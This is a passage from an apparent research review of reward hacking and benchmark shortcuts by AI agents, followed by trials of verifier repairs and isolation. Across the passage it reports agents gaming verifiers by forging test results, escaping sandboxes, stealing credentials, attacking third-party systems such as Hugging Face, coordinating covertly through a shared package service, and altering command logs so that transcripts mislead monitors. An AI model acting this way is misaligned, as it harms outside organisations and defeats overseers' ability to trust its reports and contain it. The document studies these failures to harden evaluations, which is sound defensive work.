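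Planted shortcuts may be easier to notice than accidental ones. Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the answer to a Wordle game, and agents used it less as it became harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, used the answer file every time when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. The folder in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* is in plain view and has a README explaining its contents, whereas a real leak might be one unlabelled file among thousands. The benchmark's exploitation rates are therefore more useful for comparing models and instructions than for predicting how often agents would exploit an accidental leak.

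Agents may also open a planted file out of curiosity, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. Their standard game prompts didn't prohibit reading other files, and a player who finds files beside a puzzle could reasonably think they are part of it. In some transcripts, however, models recognised a move as cheating before making it.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In 570 transcripts from runs without a monitoring notice, Ghosh found only one remark about the task looking like a test. This is weak evidence that the models suspected nothing, because the transcripts didn't include their private reasoning and two of the three models wrote little other text. The experiment with added sentences gives a rough idea of how much suspicion could matter. If suspecting a test affects Sonnet 5.5 as strongly as being told that the session is recorded, suspicion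 could cut its cheating rate to less than a third of the usual rate.

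## What laboratories report from training and internal testing

AI developers can observe shortcuts where outsiders rarely can, including in training environments and internal tests of unreleased models. In 2026, several developers described how agents had cheated in these settings. In some cases the agents also broke into other organisations' computers.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

Because reinforcement learning strengthens any rewarded behaviour, a shortcut in a training environment changes the model as well as its score. In a simplified version of this process, each round of training adjusts how often the model uses the shortcut according to how well it pays:

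new share = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here, s is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, a is the average reward for those attempts, and b is the average reward for honest ones. Suppose the shortcut always earns full marks, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and the model takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts. On a benchmark, this would raise the model's score from 20% to 20.8%. In training, the share of attempts using the shortcut would grow to 5% after one round, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. Real algorithms change the share in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

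Shortcuts spread more slowly during training when honest attempts often succeed. If honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time, the shortcut would account for only 2.4% of attempts after four rounds. On an impossible task, only cheating earns reward, so training can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments where agents can cheat, or that they can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

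OpenAI describes a case from its own training in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the results, but a flaw in the set-up let it access that copy directly. It submitted an exact copy of the original and earned the reward, so training reinforced this behavior.

Repairing a training environment doesn't remove a habit that a model has already learned. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview for this reason. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing training.

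### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

The habit of writing notes to an absent reviewer had spread from some tasks to others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the Anthropic researchers first told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production environments, where the cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect.

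Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with open models because outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments. They used programming contest problems with a verifier that accepted three known shortcuts that made failing code appear to pass. When the prompt described the shortcuts but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models knew of the shortcuts only from documents, two of the four learned to cheat.

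The effect on other behaviour was uneven. One of the most misaligned models misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across six tests, but 84% of the total came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. In another set-up, the largest model behaved better after training than before. These results support the claim that learned cheating can lead to other misconduct, but they are a poor basis for predicting whether it will in a particular model.

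Golechha and colleagues also found that a common training penalty affected what the models wrote in their reasoning. The penalty discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Models trained with it learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A developer who looked for cheating only in the reasoning would have missed it.

Inoculation prompting is a countermeasure that explicitly requests the cheating during training. In an example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for it, and the model did not learn to cheat. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to follow an unusual request, whereas a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to disobey. The technique limits the damage from shortcuts that builders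 have missed, but it doesn't fix the verifier, which still rewards the model for work it hasn't done.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer leaves many shortcuts in place. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked a third party's systems to get an answer key. It did this even after describing those systems as real. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

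This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the shortcuts from that of additional reinforcement learning, which the starting version had not had. Golechha and colleagues handled this better by also training models on the same tasks with the shortcuts disabled. As a partial check, Anthropic reports that its released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations, which makes the shortcuts a likely cause. However, a training run entirely of hackable environments is an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't show how many such environments a normal run could contain before similar behaviour appeared.

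The model behaved well in tests where there was no clear grader or where misconduct would not raise its reward. Qi and colleagues consider its misalignment very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. Removing shortcuts before training is therefore safer than relying on later tests to reveal what the model has learned from them.

### Checking environments before and during training

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated review flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and faults appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before returning to training.

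During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. Leading developers rarely publish such figures from their own training. The figure covers problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, so it is not a rate of hackable tasks, and Anthropic doesn't break it down. Earlier filtering had probably also removed some of the worst environments. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 16% of tasks that attackers beat in the Terminal Wrench audit.

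In some cases, the monitor correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training. A better monitor would not have prevented this. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Two Chinese developers have described other precautions, which Luo and colleagues summarise. The report on MiMo-V2.6, a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes an agent that attacks environments before training begins. It tries known ways of reaching an answer, searches for new ones, and helps refine the clean-up and access restrictions. BenchJack does something similar for benchmarks, but Xiaomi's agent does it before a model has earned any rewards from the leaks.

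DeepSeek found agents in its production training looking for answers through unintended parts of the environment. Its report on DSec describes controls on files and sockets (connections that programs use to exchange data), and a separate network policy for each task. A file restriction can protect a leftover answer, but an agent may still be able to get it from another program on the same machine unless sockets are restricted too. Separate network policies can block a website for one task while keeping it available to another that needs it.

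Restrictions can stop a shortcut that nobody has discovered, which an attacking agent can't do, but they can also make a task impossible. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, in an environment without internet access. The agent could not get the files, so it tried to attack the service it used to install packages. Builders who tighten access therefore need to rerun the reference solution under the new restrictions.

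### An offline environment with a way out

Many evaluators turn off web access so that agents can't look up answers. In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that makes software for training and evaluating agents, reported in *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* that turning off access had not made its environment offline. The company had set up a coding project containing a flag, then removed the file and the project history that would have revealed it. It expected every model to fail, but one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the correct flag.

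An agent's commands come from a language model that usually runs on a server elsewhere, so the container needs a connection to that server. In this case, the server could fetch web content on request, and the agent used it to find the public copy of the project and read the flag. The builders had assumed that blocking the container's own connections was enough to prevent this.

Whether this was cheating is debatable. The agent's instructions were to use the capabilities available in the environment and to keep investigating until it had evidence for the exact value, and they didn't prohibit using the web. The measurement would still have been wrong, since an evaluator would have credited the agent with solving an offline task. One success is also weak evidence of how often this had happened elsewhere, although common evaluation frameworks used similar set-ups.

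Prime Intellect changed its software so that a task's list of permitted sites also applies to anything the model server fetches. Meridian Labs made similar changes to Inspect, its evaluation framework. Prime Intellect also found that several programs for running models could fetch content from addresses an attacker chose. It reported the vulnerabilities to the programs' developers, who have since fixed them.

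A CTF organiser who followed the advice to test network blocks from inside a container might still have missed this route, because ordinary web requests did fail. A better test would also try to fetch a page that should be blocked through every service the agent can reach.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

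OpenAI ran the agents in containers with no direct internet connection, and agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. But the containers shared an internal service for installing software packages. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another there, and they exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in the service to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

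#### Impossible tasks

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). According to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed as intended kept looking for another way, as they did on AISI's misconfigured cyber test.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Even the lower estimate would mean about 269 impossible tasks, 71 more than the number no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had earned credit on some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways.

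#### Why the agents attacked

The two accounts differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so a correct flag did not prove that an agent had solved the task.

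The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way, so they did not simply submit the flags. Many tried to make a false solve look genuine. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the published solutions would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

Their finding also affects how far evaluators can trust transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had tampered with the system that runs commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. These were small tests, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means only that no attempt changed the stored logs, not that the logs contained no false information.

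#### Missed warnings and later changes

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving messages in the package service since May. In late June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service failed in early July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages in the same service.

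OpenAI has since removed the service from the research environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. The company has also extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. It says the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. Under a new rule, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule may be more important than the monitoring, because the people who received the June alert let the run continue.

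### Anthropic's tests and the live internet

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own records and found cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests in environments built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

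The false statement about the internet may have made matters worse, because it could lead an agent to mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Anthropic had previously relied mainly on the environment's configuration. It now asks partners to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. It also asks them to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs with a program that can stop them.

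The company had seen no sign of behaviour this severe in its usual checks before release. It has since added a test that imitates the problem with a misconfigured CTF task that has no permitted solution. Like the altered tasks in ImpossibleBench, the test checks whether an agent will stop when it can't succeed within the rules.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases from its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

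- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

In these cases, evaluators gave agents live web access and relied on them to respect websites' restrictions and the limits of their own tools, which the agents sometimes did not do. Unlike the earlier cases, these did not depend on a false belief that the internet was unavailable. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut off live web access for internal evaluations. This is a more reliable safeguard than another instruction in the prompt, but evaluators then need saved or simulated websites for any task that involves browsing, and must check that the task still works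 with them.

### Missing totals and limited access

Developers decide which failures to publish and how much detail to give. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities. That is reasonable, but it means readers cannot check the company's judgement that the cases had minimal impact.

The reports also rarely give the totals needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but not how many there were or how many environments it searched. Anthropic gives a share for its April review, but not the number of environments or how many had rewarded cheating. CTF organisers' post-mortems rarely give such totals either, but outsiders can play many of the challenges afterwards, while few can examine a company's training environments.

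METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The problem is therefore not confined to one company, but we can't tell from these incidents which company's agents misbehave most, because a developer that searches harder and publishes more will have more incidents on record.

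Even a careful search can miss cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Anthropic reports no further cases as serious as the four.

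METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI without payment and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but they could not run the main model, and how its behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and it removed some context about how the model was trained. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

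## Trials of repairs and design changes

After patching an environment, builders usually rerun the old attack and check that the reference solution still passes. This shows only that one attack no longer works and one honest answer still earns credit. A better trial is to run a new attack on the patched version and measure how often honest agents still succeed.

### One round of patches on ten benchmarks

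After BenchJack successfully attacked ten benchmarks, Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch each of them. The patches stopped nearly all the original attacks. BenchJack then analyzed the patched code and built a new attack for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the first attack | Tasks passed by the new attack | Weakness that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) | Text matching accepted an answer full of guesses |
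| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) | Agents could declare a task impossible without giving a reason |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) | Some checks ran on a machine the agent had controlled |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) | In Python projects, the agent's files could still alter test results |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) | The grader still ran the agent's code inside its own program |
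| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) | The agent's code could still forge test results |
| SkillsBench | Nearly all of 88 | 79 (90%) | The agent could still replace the testing software |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) | The agent could still replace software that the tests used |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) | Public data still revealed the hidden answers |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) | The agent could still write the score file |

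The rate fell by more than half only on the first four benchmarks in the table. Many of the failed patches were designed to recognise tampering instead of making it impossible. SWE-bench Verified's patch rejected certain kinds of file, so the new attack used another kind. SkillsBench's patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the new attack used larger ones.

According to Wang, Li and colleagues, isolation was the best predictor of whether a patch held. Isolation means that the verifier relies on evidence produced outside the agent's control. Deterministic scoring and structured output also helped, but only where isolation was already in place. With deterministic scoring, the verifier applies fixed rules, so there is no language-model judge for the agent to influence. With structured output, the verifier receives results in a defined format and doesn't have to search printed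 text for signs of success, which the agent's code could also print.

This explanation is plausible, but Wang, Li and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and some benchmarks don't fit it neatly. They list OSWorld and AgentBench as examples both of good separation and of an agent sharing space with its verifier. Isolation protects against grader gaming, but it can't hide answers that are already on the web. After MLE-bench's patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, the new attack still passed as many contests as the old one, because the answers could be reconstructed from public data.

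Builders can add isolation to an existing benchmark, although it takes more work than blocking a few files. Wang, Li and colleagues' patch for SWE-bench Pro moved the program that reads the test results out of the agent's container, made the workspace read-only and cut off the network. They credit these changes for SWE-bench Pro's rate being much lower than SWE-bench Verified's. This seems to contradict their argument that patches to the code can't make up for a design without isolation.

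Even SWE-bench Pro's 23% somewhat understates the benchmark's weakness, because the new attack worked only on Python projects. These supply 266 of the 731 tasks, and the attack passed 64% of them.

### Three rounds on four benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the cycle of attacking and patching on the four benchmarks that had improved most after the first patches. Within three rounds, the attack rate reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld and fell below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Because they chose these four for their early improvement, the result is weak evidence of how the other six would respond.

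A rate of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further attack. The coding software Claude Code ran both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might find attacks that Claude Code missed.

The study didn't measure whether honest agents could still pass, and some of the first-round patches would have lowered their scores. One OSWorld patch requires an agent to take at least three other actions before declaring a task impossible, so an agent that immediately recognises the problem and says so fails. Another gives a zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's machine, however well the agent does.

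A patch to MLE-bench required submissions to beat the gold-medal threshold instead of just reaching it. In one contest, the threshold was already a perfect score, so neither the attack nor any honest submission could win gold. Wang, Li and colleagues count the attack's failure there as a success for the patch.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues designed their repair process to catch this kind of mistake. It uses three language-model agents, each in its own environment:

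1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. It has up to three attempts per round, and the loop ends if they all fail.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the tests or the container's set-up to block it. It can't edit the instruction.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong.

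Without the solver, a fixer could stop every attack by rejecting every answer. Each accepted patch becomes the target of the next attack, for up to ten rounds.

The hacker can read the verifier's code for most of the process, an advantage that agents don't normally have in an evaluation. Fixers working on different tasks can also share general repairs through a common store. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was used as both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the repairs would hold against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The repair runs, comparisons and tests cost about $5,000 in total model fees.

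#### KernelBench and the blocked technique

Zhong and colleagues collected 15 published ways of cheating on KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro try them 133 times. They counted an attack as successful if the verifier reported a speed-up of at least 12x.

After the repairs, the success rate of published attacks fell from 62% to 0%. When the model was told to cheat but not how, the success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it fell from 61% to 0%.

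Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of a solver on KernelBench to save time. One of the fixer's patches disabled the standard way of compiling custom GPU code from a Python program, which is the method shown in the task's instruction. The reference solution doesn't use this method, so it still passed.

| KernelBench verifier | Published attacks that succeeded | Unhinted attacks that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
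|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Produced by the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After relaxing two restrictions | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The loop's own output was useless as a benchmark because it rejected both honest solutions and cheating. Zhong and colleagues fixed this by showing the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asking for the smallest change that would let it pass. The published result, in which 0% of attacks succeeded and honest solutions still passed, depends on this extra step.

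Relaxing a restriction can also let attacks succeed again. Applying the same changes to the fifth-round verifier raised the success rate of unhinted attacks from 0% to 61%. By the eighth round, the fixers had added enough other defences to make the changes safe.

Sharing repairs had mixed effects. The final verifier for the task used in the evaluation contained contributions from fixers working on 13 other tasks. But in the eleventh round, one fixer noticed the disabled compiling method and restored it. A later update from the common store then brought the faulty patch back, so a shared repair needs testing on every task that adopts it.

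#### Smaller gains on Terminal-Bench

Zhong and colleagues used a real solver on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. The success rate per attempt fell from 50% to 39% for published attacks and from 39% to 17% for unhinted attacks. The share of tasks with at least one successful unhinted attack in three attempts fell from 56% to 30%.

KernelBench's tasks share a single verifier, so fixers working on 100 tasks were in effect repairing the same program. Terminal-Bench's tests differ by task, so a repair to one usually does little for another. This difference explains why the gains were smaller overall on Terminal-Bench, but not why published attacks fell so much less than unhinted ones.

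This is probably because all eight published attacks tamper with the environment or the software that the tests depend on, and the repaired tests still ran in the agent's container. A fixer can write a stricter test, but an agent that controls the machine may be able to replace the software that runs it. Attackers without a hint more often exploit weak checks in individual tasks, which stricter tests can fix.

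The stricter tests also rejected more honest work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 65%. On one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression, and the fixer added a test that compared the program's internal calculations with a reference. The test caught fake solutions but also rejected agents that had made a reasonable change to the model. The solver had approved the patch because its own solution happened to pass the new test.

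Some tasks can't be repaired by improving the tests. In one, the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. The task needs a different environment or has to be removed from the benchmark.

### A separate container for the verifier

If the shared container explains the weak result on published attacks, moving the verifier out of it should help. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Their system first runs the reference solution in a disposable container and lists the files the solution changes. After each attempt, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh container, where the verifier checks them. A version of the hacker-fixer loop then repairs both the verifier and the list.

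OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models attacked the repaired tasks. The table shows the results for one of these models, Claude Opus 5, as a share of attempts. The first column is from ordinary runs, in which the model was not told to cheat.

| Version of the tasks | Ordinary runs that passed | Unhinted attacks | Published attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code |
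|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Loop only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate container and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most of the published attacks, while the loop alone stopped few. This is much stronger evidence for isolation than a comparison between ten different benchmarks, because the tasks and the attacker stayed the same. It also supports the explanation for Zhong and colleagues' modest result, although the two studies' rates are not directly comparable because they used different models and tasks.

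Separation made almost no difference to an attacker that could read the verifier's code. Such an attacker can submit files that exploit a weak check, and these still work when the verifier runs in a separate container. Even with both measures, the attacker succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Agents rarely have the code during an evaluation, but the result shows that many weaknesses remained that a more capable model could discover.

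#### What repeated repair adds

Zeng and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task before making a single repair. Attackers with the verifier's code succeeded against the repaired tasks in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The full loop did better because some weaknesses appear only after an earlier repair. On a task to fix an astronomy program, the fixer first stopped the agent from submitting its own tests. The next attack targeted software that the new tests relied on. The fixer replaced that software, and later attacks fabricated answers or ended the test run early. After the full loop, three attacks by Opus 5 with access to the code all failed, while three attacks on the version with a single repair all succeeded.

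Later rounds gave smaller improvements. The success rate of attackers with the code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five.

When the hacker inside the loop did not have the verifier's code, the final tasks still let through 91.2% of attacks by a model that did. Builders who attack their own benchmarks should therefore give the attacker the verifier's code.

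#### Protecting honest solutions

The system accepts a patch only if it passes three checks. A reviewer must confirm that the patch hasn't changed what the task requires, known good solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver must complete the task without help. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks, Opus 5's success rate in ordinary runs fell to 71.2%.

The fresh solver's contribution is harder to see. Removing only that check left the rate at 91.5%, about the same as with it, while removing the replay of known solutions lowered it to 87.6%. But the solver did catch at least one serious error, in a task involving a machine-learning program. All 11 known solutions passed with the patch in place, but the patch left out a file that a new, legitimate solution needed. If builders already have a varied collection of good solutions, a fresh attempt may add little on most tasks. If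 they have only one reference solution, as on KernelBench, it can prevent a patch from breaking the benchmark.

These success rates count every ordinary run that the verifier accepted, so they may include some runs that passed without a legitimate solution. Tightening a weak verifier should therefore lower the success rate slightly, even if the verifier never rejects a legitimate solution.

#### Tasks that are harder to separate

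Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that Luna could still solve after separation. In SETA, 155 of 241 candidate tasks met their conditions, so the method may not suit the other 86 without further work.

Separation also helped less on the remaining SETA tasks. Unhinted attacks by Opus 5 fell from 90% to 63%, and then to 35% after the loop. One reason may be that many of these tasks require the agent to configure a machine. A running display, such as the one in SETA task 1219, is harder for a verifier to judge from files than a copied program. The success rate on ordinary runs also fell more for some models, dropping from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

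The results on KernelBench were almost the reverse. Separation reduced the success rate of Opus 5's unhinted attacks from 93% to 3%, and the loop reduced it to zero. But when Opus 5 was given the verifier's code, it still succeeded in 81% of attempts. The zero that Zhong and colleagues reported for the same benchmark therefore applies only to attackers who can't see how the verifier works.

The paper also gives a count of 409 hackable tasks for the Terminal Wrench audit, instead of 323. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it gives 47 of 89 tasks instead of 13. Both sets of counts are based on the same 3,632 recorded hacks, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers assigned hacks to tasks that appear in more than one collection.

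### Closing a route and closing a channel

Separating the verifier doesn't help if the agent can find the answer somewhere else. Luo and colleagues studied this problem in three repairs, and distinguish two results that a builder might achieve:

- **Route closure** means that replaying the recorded shortcut no longer retrieves the protected information.
- **Empirical channel closure** means that no fresh attempt reaches the information by any route, for a stated set of models, software and number of attempts.

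A repair can block the action an agent used and still leave other ways to reach hidden material. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had read the original fix from the project's version history. An early repair removed the fix from the history, and replaying the agent's action failed. But the container still held a readable copy of a test that was supposed to be hidden, and an agent found it in one of seven fresh attempts.

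After Luo and colleagues removed the extra copy, two models made new attempts. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the hidden test. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding another copy, eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time.

In another SWE-bench Pro repair, the task's settings also mentioned the original fix, in a field that the harness never used. A builder could easily have deleted that field, which would have made the task look cleaner without changing anything for the agent. The successful repairs removed the fix from the version history in the container that the agent received.

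The remaining case comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. Three models had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and each found a published description in a different place online. Blocking individual addresses would have left others open, so the repair cut off outside network access. In nine new attempts, no agent reached the published description, and Claude Fable 5 passed once by working from the robot's geometry.

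Luo and colleagues treat a patched task with no legitimate pass as sealed but not ready for use, because the shortcut may have been the only way to pass. Here, one success in nine shows that the task is possible, though much harder than the original scores suggested.

### Network limits and written rules

Cursor ran a larger trial of the same kind of repair by placing restrictions on SWE-bench Pro, which lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points. Cursor measured the effect through changes in scores, while Luo and colleagues judged the new transcripts. A lower score suggests that the restrictions removed some shortcuts, but someone has to read the transcripts of the remaining passing runs to find out whether agents have discovered others.

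CAISI made similar changes after finding cheating in its own evaluations. It now runs coding evaluations offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, agents can install packages and visit approved websites. CAISI adopted this policy in 2025, before OpenAI's agents used a package service to communicate and reach the internet. Evaluators who follow it should test whether the package service gives agents a way out.

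CAISI also recommends stating exactly the rules the evaluator will enforce. Its old instructions for CVE-Bench prohibited looking up any additional details about a vulnerability. Read strictly, this ruled out downloading the target software's source code, which a human researcher would normally do. The new instructions allow the download but prohibit looking up analyses or working attacks. If agents often break a rule, CAISI suggests adding a language-model judge to the scoring so that a violation automatically counts as a failure.

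These are sensible recommendations, but CAISI doesn't report how often agents cheated before and after it adopted them. The only effect it describes is that clearer rules reduced false alarms when language models reviewed the transcripts. It also doesn't give results for CVE-Bench 2.0, a revision that hardens the target servers against unintended attacks.

### Agents without orders to cheat

Most of these trials show how well a repair resists an agent told to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* instead measured how often agents used exploits while trying to complete their tasks. Simple changes to its environments reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

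In one task, an agent had to search a large log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 noticed a folder left over from the grading system and copied the finished list from it. When the researcher removed the folder, o3 solved the task by searching the log.

Removing the folder partly guarantees a lower exploit rate, because agents can no longer open it. The more useful finding is that success didn't fall. Agents in this benchmark could usually do the work without the shortcut, whereas most fresh attempts at the robot task failed. Removing shortcuts will affect scores least on tasks that agents could already solve without them.

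### CTF practices and their tested counterparts

Several of these measures resemble long-standing CTF practices, but only roughly. CTF organisers give players separate instances mainly to protect them from one another, while a separate container protects the verifier from the agent.

| CTF practice | Nearest tested measure for agents | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated instances | Running the verifier in a separate container (Zeng and colleagues) | Published attacks by Opus 5 fell from 95% to 18%, but attacks with the verifier's code only from 99% to 96% |
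| Reference solution | Using it as the only check on repairs to KernelBench (Zhong and colleagues) | The final verifier stopped every attack tested but also rejected every honest solution, until a further repair |
| Second playtester | Adding a fresh solver to other checks (Zeng and colleagues) | No visible change in the average success of ordinary runs, though it caught at least one faulty repair |
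| Second playtester told to look for shortcuts | Giving the hacker in the loop the verifier's code (Zeng and colleagues) | After repairs, attacks with the code succeeded 63% of the time instead of 91% |
| Revenge challenge | Patching a benchmark and attacking it again (Wang, Li and colleagues) | The attack rate fell by more than half on four of ten benchmarks |
| Freezing challenges before release | None | Unknown |
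| Dry run on the final machines | None | Unknown |
| Named owner for each challenge | None | Unknown |
| Prize for reporting an unintended solution | None | Unknown |

None of these studies tested human playtesters either, so the advice to use two is still based on organisers' experience. A benchmark builder could test it by randomly assigning each new task to one or two playtesters, then running the same attacks on every task. The difference in the share of hackable tasks between the two groups would show how well the second playtester prevented shortcuts.
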